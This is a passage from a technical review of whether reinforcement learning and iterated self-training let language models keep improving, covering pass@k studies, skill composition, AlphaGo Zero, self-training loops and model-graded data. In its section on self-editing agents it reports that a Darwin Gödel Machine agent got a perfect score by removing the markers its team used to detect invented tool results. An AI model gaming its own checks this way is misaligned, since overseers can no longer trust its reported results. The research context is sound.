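If RL always worked this way, repeated rounds would draw on a fixed stock of solutions and could not compound. But that stock was far from used up, since pass@1 after training with each of six RL algorithms was still more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would eventually beat the original model. Increasing the attempts per training problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but not enough to do so.

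### Skills built from other skills

A benchmark is a poor test of whether RL adds new skills if the original model can solve nearly every problem given enough attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing a task. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string of text and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters what each function did, then used RL to train it on problems that apply two functions in turn, rewarding only the correct final string. The test problems combined functions that the RL problems had not used.

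RL on two-function problems raised accuracy on three-function problems from about 5% to 30%, and on four-function problems from 1% to 15%. RL on single functions brought accuracy on those functions to about 90% but left accuracy on three-function problems near zero. Rejection fine-tuning, in which a model imitates its own correct answers, was less effective than RL when applied to the same two-function problems. It reached 15% accuracy on two functions and never exceeded 2.6% on three, while RL reached 64% and 27%.

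Compounding would need results like these. Raising accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to 15% raises the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 15% to 93%, so a second round could train on problems that were nearly useless to the first. But accuracy roughly halved with each added function, so one round lets the model solve problems with only a few more functions. The model had also already learned the individual functions by imitation, and RL taught it only to combine them.

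The new skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL on strings alone, the model solved 35% of three-step Countdown problems, provided it had already learned the basic steps. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that RL on Countdown itself also generalized to longer problems and to solutions with unfamiliar structures. Models learned to split a problem into two similar halves before they learned long, lopsided chains, some of which remained difficult.

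Similar gains appear with ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Compared with RL on separate problems, RL on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

Other experiments found that models could not combine skills so easily. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed when a problem required two skills together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because the training never rewarded combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports that explanation. It found that training on combined tasks also improved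 the individual skills, while training on individual skills helped less with the combined tasks.

That explanation does not account for the results of *Select and Improve* (2026), in which RL did reward combining skills. The training problems chained three to five calculations. RL helped a great deal if the model had already seen two-part examples during supervised fine-tuning, and not at all if it had seen only single calculations. The length of the chains may explain why this result differs from Yuan's. Yuan's model started with two-step problems, which it could sometimes solve, whereas a model that starts with three to five steps may almost never earn a reward.

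### Problems that start at zero

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested problems that a model had never solved. It adapted a puzzle game called Manufactoria into a small programming language that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000.

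Ordinary RL made no progress because every attempt earned the same reward, zero. The team then rewarded programs for each test case they passed. Partial scores improved for about 100 steps, then stalled with almost no complete solutions. From there, the team switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, or some 350,000 attempts, and then jumped to nearly 100%.

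RL therefore took this model far beyond what 128 attempts could reveal before training. The result also shows that early gains can be a poor predictor of later ones. Measurements every 100 steps would have shown almost no gain four times in a row, even though the run was about to succeed.

The method did not work on a harder family of puzzles, where partial scores rose a little but complete solutions never appeared. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were of the right kind. The target puzzles required finding a pattern in a sequence of colours. Practice on other pattern puzzles led to near-complete mastery of them, while practice on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not. In all these experiments, people chose the partial credit or the easier problems. For RL to keep extending a model's abilities by itself, the training process would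 have to find these intermediate steps.

A second set of experiments tested how far new skills spread by training the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL on basic versions of the task, it solved 50–75% of slightly harder versions but fewer than 10% of the hardest. Its success rate on several combinations of features that it had practised only separately rose from almost zero before RL to 60–70%. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills was easier here than in *OMEGA* because joining two pieces of simulation code doesn't require a new line of reasoning. The model still solved almost none of the problems that required a new idea, such as finding a starting position that makes the motion repeat perfectly.

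Longer training also widened the range of problems a model could solve in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). According to Sun and colleagues, *ProRL* found these gains on tasks where the starting model had performed poorly, specifically puzzles built from letters on a grid. In Yue's run, the range narrowed as training continued, so length alone does not decide the outcome. How often the model succeeds before training seems to matter more.

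### Individual moves in chess

In the chess experiments behind the joint law for pretraining and RL, Shen and colleagues also measured the probability that a 50-million-parameter model gave to each legal move before and after RL. They averaged over 128 samples of the model's reasoning for each puzzle.

If RL only concentrated existing preferences, it might raise every probability to the same power:

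$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ and $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ are the probabilities of move $a$ in position $s$ before and after RL. When $\alpha$ is above 1, likely moves become more likely and rare moves rarer. The best-fitting $\alpha$ rose from 1.05 after 50 training steps to 1.35 after 750, so on average RL did shift probability toward moves that were already likely. But this formula accounted for only 17% of the overall change.

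The formula also can't change the order of the moves, but RL sometimes did. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. In one case, the correct move had almost no probability after pretraining and was still unlikely after supervised fine-tuning. RL made it the model's first choice, though a wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

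These opposite effects help explain why pass@16 stayed almost flat for the larger chess models while pass@1 rose. They also affect a second round of RL, which has more successes to reinforce where correct moves have become more likely and fewer where wrong moves have become entrenched.

The chess result does not show that RL adds moves the model could not already play, because a move with a 3% probability has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts. During RL, the models explored more and better alternatives, but they did not search deeper and still did poorly on continuations of more than five moves.

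### Coverage and transfer in larger models

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues looked for both effects in language models. They gave Qwen3-14B-Base up to 1,024 attempts per problem before and after two RL runs from their study of RL curves, one on mathematics and the other on a mix of mathematics and coding.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, before | Pass@1, maths RL | Pass@1024, before | Pass@1024, maths RL | Pass@1024, maths and coding RL |
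|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73% | 87% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| AIME 2024 | 16% | 33% | 90% | 83% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | 12% | 24% | 77% | 83% | 90% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 20% | 26% | 63% | 64% | 60% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 37% | 46% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| BoxNet (puzzles) | 4% | 10% | 34% | 51% | 67% |

Pass@1 rose on every benchmark, while pass@1024 rose on some and fell on others. Several of the differences are small. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so the fall on the 2024 contest and the rise on the 2025 contest after maths RL are two problems each. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice, so random guessing would score close to 100% in 1,024 attempts. The drop there means that the RL-trained model kept repeating the same wrong choices, and it is weak evidence of lost knowledge.

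The increase is much larger on BoxNet, the benchmark where the original model succeeded least often. Gemma, a model from another developer, also went from 16% to 30% pass@1024 on BoxNet after maths RL, even though its pass@1 fell from 9% to 7%.

The team also compared the strategies behind the answers, such as solving a problem by algebra or by checking every case. In 16 attempts per question, Qwen used an average of 3.24 strategies before RL and 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy absent from the 16 attempts at the same question before RL. On one coding question, all 16 answers before RL compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 after RL used a faster binary search. These results are weak evidence that RL added new strategies, because a strategy that the original model uses in 5% of attempts has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16.

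Cheng and colleagues prove that pass@k can rise or fall at large $k$ even if RL never adds a strategy. At 1,024 attempts, the score depends mostly on problems the model solves about once in 1,000 tries. RL raises the score if it makes rare correct strategies more common, and lowers it if it makes them rarer. So neither Yue's result nor the BoxNet gain can settle whether RL creates new strategies.

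The same theory describes how training on one problem affects another. With a single training problem $x$, the probability of choosing strategy $z$ on a new problem $x'$ becomes

$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x')\left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x)}{\pi_0(z \mid x)}\right]^{c}$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_t$ are the probabilities before and after training, and $c$ measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two problems are. Suppose a model uses algebra 20% of the time and exhaustive search 80% of the time on both problems, and RL on the first reverses those shares. With $c = 0.5$, the model will use each strategy half the time on the second problem. If only algebra works there, its chance of choosing a working strategy rises from 20% to 50%. If only search works, the chance falls from 80% to 50%.

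Measured transfer was similarly mixed. Both models below trained on the same mathematics problems:

| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 21.0, 23.6 | 24.4, 21.0 |
| Planning | 54.3, 66.1 | 69.3, 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4, 47.3 | 38.1, 35.9 |
| Tool use | 30.9, 22.7 | 43.3, 52.6 |
| Instruction following | 66.2, 59.6 | 69.3, 68.1 |

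The two models moved in opposite directions on four of the five tests. RL in one domain can therefore improve the starting point for later training in another, but developers can't rely on this. Gains in mathematics are not evidence that the same training improved a model's planning or tool use, both of which AI research requires.

### New mathematics as evidence

The open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 are a far larger test of these models' limits. When an OpenAI system resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, it could not have copied a published solution, because none existed. This rules out the crudest sceptical view, that models can only repeat what they have read.

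The success reflects pretraining, RL and the search for a proof together, so it does not show that RL supplied the missing ability. To isolate RL's contribution, researchers would have to give the pretrained model the same tools and number of attempts. A new proof can also consist of familiar steps in an order nobody had tried, which is compatible with both Yuan's account, that RL teaches models to combine skills, and Yue's, that RL makes rare solutions common.

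For long arguments, the difference between those accounts may matter little in practice. Suppose a proof needs 200 steps, and a pretrained model gets each one right 90% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If RL raised the reliability of each step to 99%, the model would succeed about once in seven attempts without learning any new kind of step. Concentrating existing abilities can thus make previously unreachable results achievable, but the gains on problems of the same length are limited. Perfect reliability would raise the success rate only another sevenfold, and the model still could not complete a proof that needed an unfamiliar kind of step.

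## Repeated self-training when answers can be checked

If RL can extend what a model solves, developers can use the improved model to produce new training data and then train it again. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) includes compounding in its definition of self-improvement, in which each round "depends on and amplifies prior results". In published experiments, language models trained this way usually improve for two or three rounds and then stall, even with a reliable check on every answer. The loops that kept producing gains the longest were in board games and arithmetic, and they had a steady supply of slightly harder problems.

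### One round and its variants

In each round of self-training, the model attempts every problem in a set, usually several times. A verifier checks the answers, and the model trains only on the attempts that pass. The new model then attempts the problems again. RL follows the same cycle but updates the model after every batch, whereas self-training goes through the whole set before training.

With unlimited samples, one round would be enough. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, show that the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ would become

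$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid q) = \frac{\pi_t(a \mid q)}{\alpha(q)} \ \text{ if } a \text{ is correct, and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $\alpha(q)$ is the chance that the old model answers $q$ correctly. The new model would make no more mistakes on these questions. Further rounds help only because real samples are limited, so a question with no correct attempt in the first round may get one in the second.

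Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber named the general method expert iteration in 2017, in work on the board game Hex. A slow search acts as the expert, finding better moves than a neural network would choose alone. The network learns to imitate the search. Most versions for language models replace the search with repeated sampling and a filter.

*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares the main variants. In STaR, the model makes one attempt at each question, always choosing the most probable next token, and trains on the correct attempts. In ReST-EM, it makes several random attempts at each question and trains on all the correct ones. Both methods restart from the original model in every round to avoid overfitting, so progress carries over only through the training data. Iterated preference training also uses the wrong attempts, pairing each with a correct attempt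 at the same question and training the latest model to favour the correct one.

### Self-play in Go and chess

The best-known example of a self-training loop with long-lasting gains is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). It started from random play and used no human games. Its neural network assigned a probability to each possible move and estimated who would win. Before every move, a tree search used the network to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and it usually found better moves than the network would have played alone. The network was then trained to predict the moves chosen by the search and the winner of the game, and the improved network helped later searches find even better moves.

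After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, its network was rated only 3,055, which means it would win about one in 200,000 games against the full system. So even at the end of training, search gave the network a far stronger player to imitate. Its successor, AlphaZero, used almost the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi, and overtook the chess program Stockfish after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

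The rules of these games also determine who has won, so the reward contains no errors that could build up over time. Each system played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. A player that trains against a fixed opponent eventually wins almost every game and learns little from the results, whereas one that trains against an equal opponent still loses about half its decisive games, however strong it becomes.

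The gains lasted, but they did not accelerate. The ratings of both systems rose steeply at first and flattened later in training.

### Two or three good rounds

Gains from repeated self-training usually level off much sooner in language models. Zhong and colleagues first used 1,000 worked examples from DeepSeek-R1 to teach three Qwen models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, to reason. The models then trained themselves on several thousand more questions with known answers, from medical exams and grade-school mathematics.

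Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EvoCoT*, started from models already trained with RL and concentrated on problems those models had failed in all eight attempts. Their method shows the model the correct answer, asks for reasoning that leads to it, and keeps the reasoning only if the model can reach the answer from it. RL then trains the model to finish the solution from part of that reasoning, and the part shrinks step by step until only the question remains.

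The table gives average scores in percent. The first five rows cover Zhong's two tests, and the EvoCoT rows cover six mathematics benchmarks.

| Loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.5 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| ReST-EM | 62.5 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| HSIR, imitation | 62.5 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 71.3 |
| Iterated preference training | 62.5 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| HSIR, preference training | 62.5 | 70.9 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
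| EvoCoT, R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| EvoCoT, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| EvoCoT, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

ReST-EM gained 4.7 points in the first round, 1.9 in the second and 0.7 in the third. Each later gain was about 0.4 times the one before, although every round used the same number of attempts per question. If that ratio held, all later rounds together would add about half a point.

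HSIR, Zhong's own method, tries to correct the dominance of easy questions in the training data. With ten attempts at each question, one that the model gets right 90% of the time supplies nine examples on average, while one that it gets right 5% of the time supplies half an example. HSIR looks for failed attempts that stated the right answer before going wrong, cuts the reasoning off there, and has the model answer at once. Nearly 70% of the questions with no correct attempt had at least one such failure, though some of these must be luck because the exam was multiple-choice. HSIR also discards repetitive reasoning. It raised scores in every round, but most of its advantage came in the first, and the later gains of its imitation version shrank, as they did for ReST-EM.

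A comparison by Zhong and colleagues separates the benefit of repeating the loop from the benefit of taking more samples. RFT made 30 attempts at each question with the first model and trained once, while ReST-EM spread the same number of attempts over three rounds. RFT scored 67.4% and ReST-EM scored 69.7%, so sampling from improved models added about two percentage points.

The averages also combine two subjects with different results. On the medical exam, iterated preference training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 62.5% to 60.6%. Most of STaR's average gain came from grade-school mathematics.

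EvoCoT greatly improved performance on the problems it targeted, raising the smallest model's score on the MATH training problems from 56% to 88%. The gain on test problems was much smaller, and over half of it came from one contest set of 40 problems. All three models' scores fell in the third round, and the Llama model finished below its starting score.

Liu, Li and colleagues examined why some problems remained unsolved. About 10% of these had wrong answers in the dataset. For others, the model could not construct a valid argument even when given the answer. It sometimes rejected the answer and sometimes attached it to unrelated reasoning. Another round cannot help with such problems unless the model has learned something relevant in the meantime.

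### A perfect verifier is not enough

*ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. The goal was to shorten proofs, divide them into more independent parts, or reduce the number of outside results they name. Lean checked whether each rewrite was valid, and a simple count measured the improvement, so wrong answers in the dataset cannot explain the stall. The table shows the average improvement per proof, using the best of 16 rewrites.

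| Aim | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter proofs | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| More independent parts | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| Fewer named results | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | – |

Ahuja and colleagues mixed old and new data in each round to prevent decline, but the model still peaked in the second or third round. They think it had learned the most common and useful kinds of rewriting by then, so later rounds offered fewer new kinds and noisier examples.

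For the first two aims, the second round brought a larger gain than the first. EvoCoT showed the same pattern in both Qwen models. Someone who stopped after two rounds would have found that the ratio of the second gain to the first was above 1 and might have predicted that gains would keep growing, but progress ended just after that.

These experiments were small by the standards of a commercial developer, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, modest sets of problems and at most four rounds. They show that an accurate verifier is not enough by itself to keep a model improving, but they do not establish how many rounds of improvement a much larger effort could sustain.

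### Why gains grow and then fade

Liu, Dong and colleagues explain both the early growth and the later stall. Suppose a model attempts $n$ questions once each and gets a share $x$ of them right. It then has about $nx$ correct answers to learn from. The error from learning on a limited sample shrinks with the square root of its size, so a better model, which gets more answers accepted, also learns more accurately in the next round. Leaving out a small correction for chance, the guaranteed share of correct answers after the round is

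$$F(x) = 1 - \gamma - \frac{b}{\sqrt{x}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the small share of questions on which the model does far worse than its average. The constant $b$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it falls as the number of questions $n$ rises.

Take invented values of $\gamma = 0.05$ and $b = 0.2$, and a model that starts at 10%. Its guaranteed score rises to 32%, 60%, 69% and 71% over four rounds and then stops. The second gain is larger than the first, and the third is about a third of the second. The ratio between one gain and the next is roughly the slope of $F$:

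$$r \approx \frac{b}{2x^{3/2}}$$

In this example, $r$ is above 1 while the model gets fewer than about 22% of questions right, and it falls to 0.17 by the time the score reaches its ceiling. The feedback is strongest when correct answers are rare, because each improvement then increases their number by a large proportion. A model that already gets 70% right can increase its number of correct answers by less than half.

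Four times as many questions would halve $b$ and raise the ceiling from 71% to 84%. With the original number of questions, the guarantee fails for a model that starts above the ceiling or below about 5%, where it has too few correct answers to learn from. The formula gives only a lower limit on performance, so a real model may do better.

The team's experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Over three rounds on grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-32B gained 2.9, 1.6 and 0.7 points. On an easier set of problems, it fell slightly, from 97.9% to 96.7%. The number of questions also mattered. Qwen3-8B rose from 27.5% to 30.7% with 2,400 questions per round, but fell to 23.5% with 600. With 2,400 questions and up to 16 attempts at each, it reached 32.9%.

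Zhong's experiments provide an independent check on the proposed mechanism. The average training set in ReST-EM grew from 44,700 examples in the first round to 51,000 in the second and 53,600 in the third. Better models got more answers accepted, and the growth slowed as the theory predicts. The total was also capped because each question got only ten attempts.

### From easy problems to hard ones

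A developer can postpone the shortage of useful problems by starting with easy ones and moving to harder ones. The model solves many of the easy problems and learns from its correct answers. If this also improves its performance on harder problems, it will have more correct answers to learn from when it reaches them. Liu, Dong and colleagues prove that such a curriculum can give a better guarantee than a fixed mixture, provided that the steps in difficulty are moderate and each round has enough questions. The order hardly matters if the steps are too small, and if they are too large, practice on one level leaves the model with too few correct answers at the next.

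They tested this with Qwen3-8B on ten kinds of mathematics problem, after excluding kinds for which the order made little difference. Three rounds that moved strictly from easy to medium to hard gave a higher final score than a constant mixture for six kinds and a lower one for four. A gradual shift worked better than a strict one for nine of the ten. The best schedule added 17 points on sums with several additions and subtractions, but only 0.3 on identifying the digit in a given position. The tests measured scores after three rounds, so they show that a curriculum can raise the final score, but not how many more rounds of improvement it would sustain.

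### Addition with 100 digits

The clearest case of accelerating gains comes from arithmetic. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a network of only 14 million parameters on 2 million correct sums with numbers of up to 16 digits. They reversed the digits so that the network could carry from one column to the next as it wrote each answer. In each later round, the network answered 50,000 sums with numbers one digit longer and trained on its own answers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. In a similar test, a network first trained to copy strings of up to 10 digits learned to copy strings of more than 120.

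Nobody checked the answers in these runs. The loop worked because a network that had mastered sums of one length was almost always right on sums of the next length. At 100 digits, getting 99% of sums right requires getting about 99.99% of the individual digits right.

The number of extra digits the network could reliably handle, beyond the lengths it had trained on, also rose roughly in line with the number of rounds. When Lee and colleagues let each round include every length that the network already answered with at least 99% accuracy, the maximum length grew exponentially. If a network could always handle numbers 10% longer than those it had trained on, for example, it would go from 16 digits to 100 in about 20 rounds, instead of 84 at one digit per round. For multiplication, a faster schedule took the network from 5-digit to 10-digit numbers in 19 rounds instead of 41.

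Measured in digits per round, this is compounding in the strongest sense, since earlier rounds made later ones more productive. But the faster schedule used test results to choose the next lengths, so it depended on information about the correct answers. The problems are also unusually regular, because adding 100-digit numbers takes the same steps as adding 16-digit numbers, repeated more times without error. A harder problem in research mathematics may require an idea that no easier problem contains.

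The same loop failed on less regular tasks when nothing filtered the answers. With digits in the normal order, accuracy on addition fell within ten rounds because mistakes at one length led to more mistakes at the next, which the team calls an error avalanche. Discarding answers that were much shorter than the others in the batch prevented this, and accuracy stayed above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits. Multiplication worked best when the team also trained five networks and kept only the answers on which at least four agreed. In one set of problems, this raised the share of correct answers from 31% to 93%.

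Accuracy also depends on what the filter checks. In a maze-solving task, checking that every move was legal preserved accuracy much better than checking only that the path ended in the right place. A path can reach the right place through illegal moves, and the network would then learn from those moves. Filtering by agreement among three networks worked about as well as checking every move.

The network tolerated many more deliberately added wrong answers after 20 rounds of training than after 5. Its accuracy on sums it had once answered wrongly fell further as it kept training on those wrong answers, but it treated them as exceptions and continued to learn the general rule.

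### Rising scores and shrinking variety

Repeated self-training can raise scores while leaving later rounds less to work with. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) ran five rounds of imitation, preference training, or a mixture of the two on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The first round used the dataset's solutions, and later rounds used the models' own answers. Scores on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions generally rose, then levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. LLaMA2-7B gained the most in mathematics with imitation, rising 12 points to 54%.

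The team then looked at problems that a later model solved but the first-round model had failed. The first-round Mistral model solved nearly all of them when given up to 64 attempts at each. This matches what Yue's team found for RL, that training made existing solutions more frequent. It is weaker evidence than theirs because the comparison tends to select problems that the first model had only just missed. The common-sense test is also multiple choice, so random guessing would find most answers within 64 attempts.

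Over the same rounds, the models' answers became more alike in wording, meaning and the equations they used. One possible explanation is limited sampling. If a method accounts for 1% of a model's correct solutions to a problem, ten correct samples will miss it 90% of the time, leaving the next model no example of it to learn from. Each round can lose rare methods this way, and filtering out wrong answers cannot bring them back. Later models are then less likely to solve problems that need those methods.

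The models also became less able to apply their skills elsewhere. Training with the imitation loop on grade-school problems lowered scores on algebra problems from a harder benchmark. Preference training improved the overall algebra score but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels. Zhong and colleagues found a sharper decline in a 7-billion-parameter model after iterated preference training on grade-school mathematics. Its medical exam score was 52.6% after the first round, 48.4% after the second and 41.3% after the third. Single stages of training cause similar forgetting, but here it grew with each round. HSIR kept the same score almost constant at about 53%, so such losses are not inevitable.

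### Agents that rewrite their own program

A loop can also improve the software around a model without changing the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a programming agent that edits its own code. The code determines how the agent reads files, makes changes and checks its work, while the language model does the reasoning. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it propose and write a change to its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. It keeps working versions in the archive even if they score below the current best, because a weaker agent may lead to a better one later.

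Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14% to 31% on a second benchmark. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes, instead of the improved agents, progress slowed earlier. This suggests that the improvements helped produce further improvements, because the benchmark measured the same skill the agent needed to edit its own code.

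The fixed language model limits how far this process can go, since a better program can only make better use of the same abilities. The gains took many rounds and did not accelerate. The agents also sometimes exploited the test. In one experiment meant to stop an agent from inventing the results of tools it had not run, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers the team used to detect invented results.

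### What keeps a loop going

The loops differ most clearly in where harder problems came from and how the system found better answers than it would normally give:

| Loop | Source of harder problems | Source of better answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | An opponent that improves with the player | Tree search | Gains over 40 days |
| Reversed addition | One more digit in each round | Reliable performance just beyond the training lengths | From 16 digits to 100 |
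| ReST-EM | None | Correct answers among ten attempts | Each gain about 0.4 times the last |
| EvoCoT | Fewer hints on the same problems | Reasoning written with the answer in view | Peak in round 2 |
| ImProver 2 | None | The best of several rewrites | Peak in round 2 or 3 |

Because these systems differ in many other ways, the table can only suggest what matters. A long-lasting loop seems to need new problems that the model solves often enough to learn from, but not so often that it learns nothing. It also seems to need a way to find better answers than the model usually gives. Tree search still found them when AlphaGo Zero was at its strongest, whereas repeated sampling finds fewer as correct answers become common and attempts become alike. Finally, errors must stay rare enough not to spread, either because a verifier catches them or because the model is already reliable at the task.

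Controlled experiments support parts of this account. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that more questions and more attempts raised the final score, and Lee's team found that filtering turned failing loops into successful ones. The supply of suitable problems is harder to test outside games and arithmetic. A programmer can make a sum harder by adding a digit, but no similar rule produces a slightly harder theorem. Software can check any formal proof, but people or another AI system still have to find the next problem worth attempting.

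## Training on model-written data and model-given grades

No program can check legal advice or a plan for an experiment the way Lean can check a proof. Instead, a developer can have the model grade its own answers or have a second model grade them. Self-training on these grades can raise scores, because models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. But the gains usually end within a few rounds, and further training can ruin the model. Whether model-written data helps a successor depends mainly on how the developer selects it.

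### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define what a set of grades is worth. Let $f$ be the model that answers, $g$ the model that grades, and $J(f)$ the average accuracy of $f$. The grades give each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a new probability:

$$f_w(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w\big(\hat{u}_g(x,y)\big)$$

Here $\hat{u}_g$ is the grade and $w$ turns it into a weight, for example 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in accuracy:

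$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If the trained model matches the accuracy of the selected answers to within $\varepsilon$, the round raises accuracy by the gap, plus or minus $\varepsilon$.

Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and its grades are right 70% of the time for good and bad answers alike. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 35 of the 50 correct ones and 15 of the 50 wrong ones. The accepted answers are 70% correct, so the gap is 20 points. For a model with accuracy $p$ and a grader with accuracy $a$, the gap is

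$$\frac{p(1-p)(2a-1)}{pa + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

A grader that guesses at random ($a = 0.5$) adds nothing. The grader that is right 70% of the time would add 17 percentage points to a model that starts at 20%, but only 5 to one that starts at 90%.

The gain from the second round depends on whether the grader's mistakes are consistent or random. If it always misjudges the same answers, the new model produces only answers that the grader accepts, including wrong ones, so grading them again removes none and accuracy stays at 70%. If the mistakes were random and independent in every round, accuracy would rise to 84%, then 93%, and approach 100%.

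Song's results look more like the first case. When Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters trained on their own selected answers to grade-school math problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast at every size. The share of problems solved at least once in many attempts also fell, perhaps because the models rejected rare correct answers. In the first round, two models gained more than the gap allowed. The team found that these models had learned to put answers in the required format, so part of their gain did not come from better reasoning.

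Larger models gained more from selection. With suitable grading methods, the relative gap, roughly the share of remaining errors that selection removes, rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute. So more pretraining can increase the gain from a round of self-training, but it did not make the gains last for more rounds.

Selection does not help on every task or for every model. On trivia questions, it added less than one point for any Qwen-2 model, probably because a model that does not know a fact cannot recognise the right answer either. On small Sudoku puzzles, selection raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but smaller models could not check their solutions well enough to benefit.

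A stronger grader helps a weaker model. In one test on grade-school mathematics, grades from a 72-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of a half-billion-parameter model by 25 points, while the small model's grades lowered the large model's accuracy by 4 points. A developer training the best model available has no stronger model to grade it.

Measuring the gap this way requires the correct answers, which a developer without an outside check may not have. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) proposes a definition that does not need them.

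### Sharpening what the model already knows

Training on a model's own outputs and grades cannot add information the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it can still help by making the model's existing knowledge easier to reach, which they call sharpening.

Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%. The most likely continuation has a probability of 50% after A and 90% after B. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces the answer that starts with A, which has a total probability of 30%, while the answer that starts with B has 36%. The model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most likely of all possible long answers can be extremely hard.

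Sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest probability gets closer to the model's most likely answer. Fine-tuning on the kept answers then trains the model to produce in one attempt what used to take many. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Phi3.5-Mini this way, using 50 samples per question. Compared with choosing the most likely token at each step, this raised accuracy by 19% on a set of harder mathematics problems, 12% on logic questions and 2% on grade-school mathematics. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50% to 55% would count as 10%. In most of their sampling tests, 10 or 20 samples gave nearly all the benefit.

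The cost depends on how often the original model already produces its likeliest answer $y^*$. Huang and colleagues measure this by

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model. If the likeliest answer has a probability of 1 in 20 on every question, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 20, and if it has 1 in a million, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is a million. They prove that in the worst case the number of samples must grow at least about in proportion to it. Under further assumptions, RL that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this cost.

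Sharpening can do little more once a model almost always gives its most likely answer, because more sampling mostly returns the same one. If that answer is wrong, sharpening makes the mistake more frequent.

### What wrong grades cost

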